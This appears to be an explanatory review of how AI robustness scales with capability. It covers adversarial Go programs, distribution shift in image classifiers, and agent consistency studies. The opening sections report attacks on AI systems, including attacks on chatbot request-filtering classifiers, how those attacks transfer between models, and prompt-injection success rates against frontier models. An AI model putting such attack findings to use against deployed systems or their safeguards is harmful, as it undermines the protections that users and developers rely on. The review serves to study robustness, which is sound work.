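Extra search in Go plays much the same role as longer reasoning in a language model. When the program from the nine-round series searched 1,024 positions per move instead of 256, the new opponent needed slightly more than four times as much training to beat it. That is close to a slope of 1, at which neither side gains. However, the defender has to do the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker trains only once. Even a lot of search doesn't guarantee safety, as the last opponent in the series shows.

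### From small models to frontier models

Go programs differ from language models in ways that could make them unusually fragile. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it developed blind spots because it faced only an equally strong opponent that played the same way. Language models learn from a far wider range of material. The Go programs also stayed fixed while an attacker practised on them, whereas a company can watch for repeated attacks and update its language model. Still, the Go experiments show that superhuman average performance is not enough to make a system robust.

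Howe and colleagues' classifiers are closer to systems in current use, since companies put similar classifiers in front of chatbots to filter requests. But the main attack on them used their gradients, which outsiders can't see in a closed model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on a different model with 8 billion, only 15% succeeded, and extra compute soon stopped helping.

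Recent frontier results partly fit the finding that larger models gain more from safety training. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in the July results for 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against Luna, compared with 20.0% against the more capable Sol. But the rate against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 was 5.9%, so differences between developers can outweigh differences in capability.

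The small-model experiments are therefore a better guide to how robustness responds to compute than to how robust any current model is. Howe and colleagues' slopes may also not hold for frontier models. Measuring the slope for a frontier model would require training several copies with different amounts of adversarial training, and only the developer can do that for a closed model.

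## Whether ordinary accuracy gains carry over to new data

If robustness scores rise slowly because an opponent is searching for failures, scores should rise more readily on tests without one. The mildest such test gives a classifier new photographs of the same kinds of things. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them in the same way.

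### Rebuilt test sets

Every model did worse on the new images.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
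| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet images was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and gains on the original tests carried over in full. Each extra percentage point on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

Later models' gains were larger on the new images than on the original test images. This is good evidence that the drop in accuracy did not happen because later models had fitted the quirks of the original images. Researchers had tuned their models against those images for about a decade, but if that explained the later gains, they should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues accept that tuning could still have added roughly the same amount to every model's drop.

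They think small differences in how people selected the images are a more likely cause. They knew what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Matching the original test's distribution of these shares gave the results above, with an average drop of 11.8 points. When they used only the photographs that workers picked most often, the average score was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet their average scores differed by 14 points, roughly the range of scores among all neural networks newer than AlexNet. This partly supports the measurement explanation, because it shows that a single score on new data depends heavily on how people chose the data. The trend across models is more informative, because it was close to a straight line for every set of photographs.

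### A straight line between two accuracies

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and to larger shifts, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy, after applying the probit transformation to both.

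Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy is the $z$ at which $\Phi(z)$ equals that accuracy, so it is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. Like log-odds, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale the points lay close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v$$

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated a slope $u$ of 0.946 and an intercept $v$ of −0.309 for ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test. An ordinary accuracy of 75% has a probit of 0.674, so the predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy is $\Phi(0.946 \times 0.674 - 0.309) = \Phi(0.329)$, or 62.9%. The same calculation predicts 74.9% for a model with 85% ordinary accuracy and 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%.

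A ten-point accuracy gain on ordinary images corresponds to a 12-point gain on the new images in ImageNetV2, but the share of errors removed is slightly smaller on the new images. When accuracy on ordinary images rises from 75% to 85%, errors fall by 40% on those images and by 32% on ImageNetV2.

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images. It held for neural networks and for simpler methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

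Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple way that such a line could arise. Suppose the difficulty $\tau$ of the images in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a model with skill $s$ labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The probit of accuracy on any test is then a linear function of skill, so the probits on two tests are linearly related. Harder images lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. Ho and colleagues' capability index is based on a similar formula. Recht and colleagues offer their formula as an illustration rather than the true explanation. If it is roughly right, a test on shifted data is just a harder test of the same skill.

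### Methods that rise above the line

A model can do better on new data simply because it is better at the task. To separate this from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

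Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy. They fitted the line in log-odds, which gives much the same line as probits. In the example above, a model that scored 75% on ordinary images and 69% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of about six points.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, and 86 of the models used methods designed to improve robustness. It measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its standard ImageNet accuracy predicts. Hardly any of the robustness methods raised a model above that prediction. Training on far more data sometimes did, but the gains on new datasets were small. The three largest were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount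 of data scored slightly below the prediction. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one part in 32, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

A high $\rho$ isn't always useful, because a method can raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy. On one video test, Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average, but those built on a standard network were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training.

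### What CLIP's training data contributed

CLIP was the first model to score far above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP in 2021, tested it without first training it on ImageNet's labelled images. CLIP compared each photograph with the names of the classes and picked the best match. Used this way, CLIP models cut the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

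CLIP lost most of that advantage when the researchers fitted a classifier to its internal features using ImageNet's training images. Ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on shifted data fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the same objects. Ordinary gains therefore carry over reliably among models trained in a similar way, but a model can also gain accuracy by specialising in one dataset.

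CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of captions instead of class labels. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They then trained one model on the captions and another on the labels, with identical images. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two models had roughly the same accuracy on new data, and they concluded that almost all of CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do help.

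In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, to test whether the variety helped only because the web contains pictures like those in the tests. They started with about 200 million training images and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test drawing more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its score fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14%, so close lookalikes explained only about five of the 36 points by which CLIP had beaten the line.

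But removing the lookalikes had left millions of other drawings and paintings in the data. A follow-up led by the same researcher, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), trained a classifier to separate photographs from artistic images and used it to build training sets of 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artistic images |
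|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artistic images | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.6% | 40.7% |

CLIP was little more than half as accurate on artistic images when its training data contained none, so its advantage on them came largely from having trained on artistic images, though not necessarily ones similar to the test images. Its advantage on unusual photographs did not depend on artistic images, since a version trained only on photographs was about as far above the trend line as the version trained on everything. CLIP was similarly weak on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data. It read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels.

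This fits the effort explanation well. Scores on a kind of data rise quickly when developers cover it in training, and data such as paintings does not change in response.

A fairer test on unfamiliar data needs images that the web doesn't contain. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models clearly beat the best people on three of the distortions and roughly matched them on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted images.

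Targeted training helped here too. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the exact distortions it was tested on, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points, to 99.2%, compared with a ten-point drop from adversarial training in Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

### Where the line is weak or reversed

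The most worrying exception is in medical imaging. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue, using samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 95% down to about 50%, no better than chance, on the new one. The hospitals stained and scanned their samples differently, and accuracy on the familiar hospitals was almost no help in predicting which models would do well on the new one.

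The line can also fit poorly when the change to the images is simple. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. On ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply because the dataset was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

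More accurate models sometimes do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the answer. Shortcuts can have the same effect. For instance, a model might learn to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease because that hospital treats more of the serious cases. Using the shortcut better would raise the model's accuracy at that hospital and lower it elsewhere.

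Developers can check for some of these failures without labelling any new data. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, whether right or wrong. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one, which let them predict accuracy on the new data to within two points on average. On the tissue images, agreement followed no clear line, and accuracy didn't either.

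### Multimodal and language models

Models that handle both text and images still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on shifted ones and 58.9% on a harder shifted set, where guessing would probably score about 50%. Step-by-step reasoning raised a Gemini model's score on the harder set from 57.0% to 68.9% but lowered its score on the easier shifted set from 77.3% to 68.6%. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) links such losses to how far the images and text differ from the data used to teach a model to follow instructions, and tests this link across 61 kinds of shift.

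*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy before and after ten changes to prompts. The drops ranged from one point for longer text to 27 points for a task with new sentence patterns. On a set of exam questions, new symbols for the answer options lowered accuracy from 65% to 60%.

These results show that the gap persists, but not how it changes as models improve. Some older evidence addresses that question. Miller and colleagues note that a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a reading test, produced the same straight-line pattern as the image tests. Ren and colleagues' finding that more capable models did better on AdvGLUE is consistent with that pattern. Testing many 2026 models on old and new data would provide much better evidence.

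### What an opponent changes

The straight line depends on nobody choosing the shift to hurt the models. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem much like Schmidt and colleagues' noisy patterns, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ the number of values in each input. Suppose the new data move the pattern a distance $b$ in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that any particular classifier relies on, so the probit of its accuracy changes by only about

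$$\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

If the shift also weakens the pattern or adds noise, every classifier's probit shrinks in the same proportion, which sets the slope of the line. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead move the pattern directly against it, which lowers the probit by $b/\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so the probit falls about 55 times as much as it would under an untargeted shift of the same size. A shift aimed at one classifier may have little effect on another, so two models with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracies on the shifted data.

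On CIFAR-10, accuracy also fell much less on new images than on attacked ones. The ResNet-110 in Recht and colleagues' study scored 93.5% on the original test set and 85.2% on new images. Yang and colleagues' classifier, which had almost the same ordinary accuracy, scored 0% on attacked images.

Capability also predicts robustness to natural shifts much better than robustness to attackers. It explained more than 98% of the variation in image models' performance on several natural shifts, but less than a tenth of the variation in how well AI agents resisted human attackers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the image models ranged from very weak to very strong, while the agents were all fairly capable. The tissue images also show that capability can fail to carry over even without an attacker. Still, slow progress seems to depend much more on someone searching for failures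 than on unfamiliar data.

Progress against adversarial attacks does not reliably carry over to natural shifts either. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier on their new CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy was almost exactly on the line. Across the specially trained models in Taori and colleagues' study, resistance to attack had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, however, one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above the line and was 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training.

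## Whether mastering a task makes answers stable

Image classifiers that became more accurate on familiar photographs usually became more accurate on new ones too. Mastering a task might also make a model consistent, so that it gives the same answer on every run and for every wording. Two 2026 papers disagree about this. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability of AI agents lags behind their accuracy and needs separate work. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues conclude that models become stable once they master a task, and that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring stability.

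### Agents on repeated and reworded tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and running code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

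Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task under identical conditions, then repeated the tests with five rewordings of each task, with faults such as failing tools, and with harmless changes such as a different date format. The two most relevant scores are outcome consistency and prompt robustness. Outcome consistency is the average across tasks of $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the rewordings divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1.

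The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article about the preprint by the software company causaLens, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by only 0.03. The preprint covered 14 models and 18 months. The final paper covers 24 months and corrects a mistake in the consistency formula, so the exact rates may have changed. It still reports small reliability gains overall, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

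The parts of the score behave very differently. These results for five of the 15 agents come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Fault robustness | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
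| 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Fault handling scores are near the maximum, with 14 of the 15 agents scoring at least 0.95. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, and outcome consistency never exceeds 0.84. An agent with an outcome consistency of 0.84 succeeded on some runs and failed on others in 17% to 25% of tasks, depending on how its runs split. For an agent scoring 0.58, the range is 44% to 66%.

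Across all 15 agents, accuracy correlated only weakly with outcome consistency (about 0.3) and prompt robustness (about 0.4). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

Agents cope with broken tools but not with a rephrased request, which may be partly due to how much freedom the task leaves. On τ-bench, only a small set of actions is valid even after the request is reworded, and most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and every later step builds on its results.

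Developers' priorities may also matter. Recent models were noticeably better at stating an appropriate level of confidence, and they broke rules less often. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that developers trained for those qualities but not for consistency, though they can't check because the companies keep their training methods private.

### Agreement across 24 versions of a question

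Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine models with downloadable weights on six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA. They gave every model 24 versions of 100 questions from each dataset. Each version used one of two wordings, either two or four worked examples, one of three levels of meaningless clutter in the text, and one of two settings for the model's randomness.

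They then counted the questions on which all 24 answers matched:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{1}) = f(x_i^{2}) = \dots = f(x_i^{24})\right]$$

Here $x_i^{v}$ is version $v$ of question $i$.

Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in agreement across combinations of model and dataset. The slope was 1.05, so ten more points of performance came with about 10.5 more points of agreement. Two other measures of stability, both based on how much a question's score varied between versions, showed similar trends.

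High accuracy makes some agreement inevitable, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the results with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same independent chance of being right on every version of every question. On IMDB, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, the baseline predicts that all 24 answers would match on 33% to 54% of reviews. The actual share was 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the models exceeded the baseline by an average of 63 percentage points.

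But the baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. The IMDB result therefore shows that mistakes cluster on particular questions, not that a model becomes stable at some level of mastery. Even the most stable model changed its answer at least once on about 6% of reviews.

Models with almost the same accuracy could also differ greatly in agreement. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their agreement was 78% and 56%, respectively. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider such differences modest beside the overall trend. Much of that trend probably comes from differences between the datasets, since average performance ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. The 92.4% is therefore good evidence that models are more stable on easy tasks than on hard ones, but weaker evidence that the next model will be more stable on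 the same task, which is closer to what Rabanser and colleagues tracked.

### What each score rewards

Some of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer correctly on every question, run and wording. Over many runs, it would get the following scores.

| Chance of a right answer | Prompt robustness | Outcome consistency | Right on all 24 versions |
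|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 79% |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.996 | 98% |

Prompt robustness is perfect in every row because rewording doesn't change the average, however often individual answers change. As accuracy increases, the share of questions with 24 right answers stays close to zero for most of the range, then rises steeply near perfect accuracy, while outcome consistency falls and then rises.

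Two of these measures can differ widely on the same data, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results show. The version of the question had only a minor effect on average accuracy, so their models would probably score close to 1 on the Princeton ratio. Yet gpt-oss-20b gave matching answers across all 24 versions for only 56% of the BoolQ questions.

An agent can also get a high outcome consistency score by failing consistently. One that fails every task on every run scores 1. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy scored 0.84, as high as the one with 79.2% accuracy. Leaving out the weaker agent raises the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency from about 0.3 to 0.5.

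The same thing happens in ToRR, a collection of ten datasets of questions about tables that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used as further evidence. ToRR measures robustness by how little the score on a question varies between versions of it. Robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets, but the pattern was quite different within FinQA, a dataset of financial questions.

| Model | Accuracy on FinQA | Robustness |
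|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 0.59 |

The model that got almost everything wrong had the highest robustness of all 14 models on FinQA. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' main measure is less prone to rating a failing model as robust, because it compares answers instead of scores. An agent that fails five times with five different wrong answers is perfectly consistent by the Princeton formula but counts as unstable when researchers compare its answers. This difference probably helps explain why agreement follows performance in a nearly straight line while outcome consistency does not.

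The Princeton scores also leave little room for improvement. Ten of the 15 GAIA agents have a fault robustness of 1.00, which no later model can beat. Even the agent with 12.9% accuracy had an overall reliability of 0.69, so a perfect later model could gain only 0.31 in reliability but 0.87 in accuracy. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the shortfall from a perfect score each new model removes. The figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

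| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 48% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | about 40% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 | 17% |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 | no shortfall |

Accuracy rose by more than twice as many percentage points as reliability, but the two closed almost the same share of their gap to a perfect score. Nearly two thirds of the reliability gain came from better predictions of success. Outcome consistency hardly changed, and with only 26 tasks, a change of 0.03 could easily be chance.

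### How far the two studies conflict

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. Their most accurate GAIA agent failed about a fifth of the tasks, so it hadn't mastered them, and its instability doesn't contradict the claim that mastering a task makes answers stable.

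The Princeton agents were also more consistent than a random baseline. If the most accurate agent had a 79.2% chance of success on every GAIA task, its outcome consistency over five runs would be about 0.47. It scored 0.84, so its failures clustered on particular tasks, much as the IMDB models' mistakes did.

Researchers still disagree about what makes answers stable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attribute stability mainly to competence at the particular task. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear relationship between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's questions, and suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's design or training. But their finding covers tool faults and changed data formats, where most agents already scored near the maximum at every level of difficulty. It excludes rewording, the part of their study closest to what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested, so it is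 weak evidence against the importance of task competence.

The tasks also differ, since a model that classifies a film review gives one short answer, while an agent may take dozens of steps, each of which can change what it does next. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to closed models, tool use or strong attacks. Their evidence better supports their recommendation of models for older, simpler tasks than their prediction that agents will become stable without separate effort.

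### Questions that test the same knowledge differently

A third study, *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), seems at first to show that stability hardly improves with accuracy. The researchers started with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They trained one small model to write variants of the questions and another to check them, then gave the resulting 16,800 questions to 12 models.

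| Model | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.7% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 65.7% |

Between the smallest and largest Llama models, accuracy rose by 18 points on the original questions but only four on the variants. Accuracy on the variants therefore rose about 0.2 points for each point gained on the originals, compared with a slope of 1.05 in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study. GPT-4o, the exception, was barely more accurate than the best open model on the original questions but 28 points more accurate on the variants, so something other than accuracy on the originals made a large difference.

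Most of these variants change the meaning of the question. Some ask for the cause of an event or the right order of shuffled sentences. Others ask what a person will *not* do, so the least plausible continuation is correct. Negation caused the largest share of the losses, and plain restatement, the only kind that preserves meaning, caused the smallest. A model that fails on the variants may therefore lack a skill rather than give unstable answers. Li and colleagues also checked 350 variants by hand and found that only 86.6% met their rules, so faulty questions may account for some of the loss.

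Their results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, show how a ratio can make a weak model look robust. Qwen3.5-2B scored 46.2% on the original questions and 45.9% on the variants, a ratio of 0.99. GPT-4o scored 94.1% and 67.3%, a ratio of 0.72. By that measure GPT-4o is much less robust, although it answered far more of the variants correctly.

### Agents with missing or false information

Xu, Han and colleagues tested ten recent models on agent tasks in *AgentPerturb* (October 2026). They took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves everyday software. They made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. The changes affected the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. Every altered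 task still had a solution, though sometimes the agent had to ask the user for a missing fact.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
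| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

All ten models did worse on the altered tasks, losing an average of 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the two DeepSeek models, only one point apart on the index, lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their scores on APEX-Agents.

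Competence at the particular task predicted robustness on Toolathlon but not on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, models with higher original scores tended to lose a smaller share of their score (correlation −0.85), as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. On APEX-Agents, the correlation was 0.06. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score there and lost the largest share, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest score and lost the smallest share. Each benchmark had 25 tasks, each run once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

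The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. That counts against the idea that each model has a fixed level of robustness across tasks. A company can't safely assume that an agent that handles messy legal files well will handle messy software instructions equally well.

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest why agents handle broken tools better than misleading text. Removing a tool lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by about five points, but giving a tool a false description lowered it by 21. A missing tool is easy to notice, while a falsely described one still runs without an error message, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it. Each group had only 19 cases, and the tasks differed between groups.

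They then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that someone had changed its instructions or data. The most common mistake was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer.

Success rates also don't measure token use. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on the originals. The typical run used about the same number, and a few very long runs caused most of the increase. An agent can therefore have a stable success rate while its token use becomes much harder to predict.

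### Reasons the Princeton group could be wrong

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons to doubt their conclusion. One is that the choice of measures is partly subjective. They chose the measures before running any experiments so that their expectations about the results couldn't influence the choice. But this can't remove the effects of using a ratio with a ceiling or a formula that gives consistent failure a high score.

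Reliability may also stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough. Users might tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time even if nobody can predict its errors. Rabanser and colleagues think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt agents based on language models are on course to get there.

At that level, the two sides would have little to disagree about. A model that is 99.9% accurate across 24 versions of each question must get all 24 right for at least 97.6% of the questions, however its mistakes are spread. At 97% accuracy, roughly the level on IMDB, that minimum is only 28%. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree largely about how soon agents will reach such high accuracy on the tasks people want to hand over, and what developers should do until then.

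Their last reason is that reliability can rise more slowly than accuracy and still rise quickly. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. A straight line through the two GPT models' reliability scores on τ-bench would reach 100% within two more similar releases. If each release instead removed about 40% of the remaining shortfall, as GPT-5.5 did, it would take four or five releases to cut the shortfall to a tenth of its present size.
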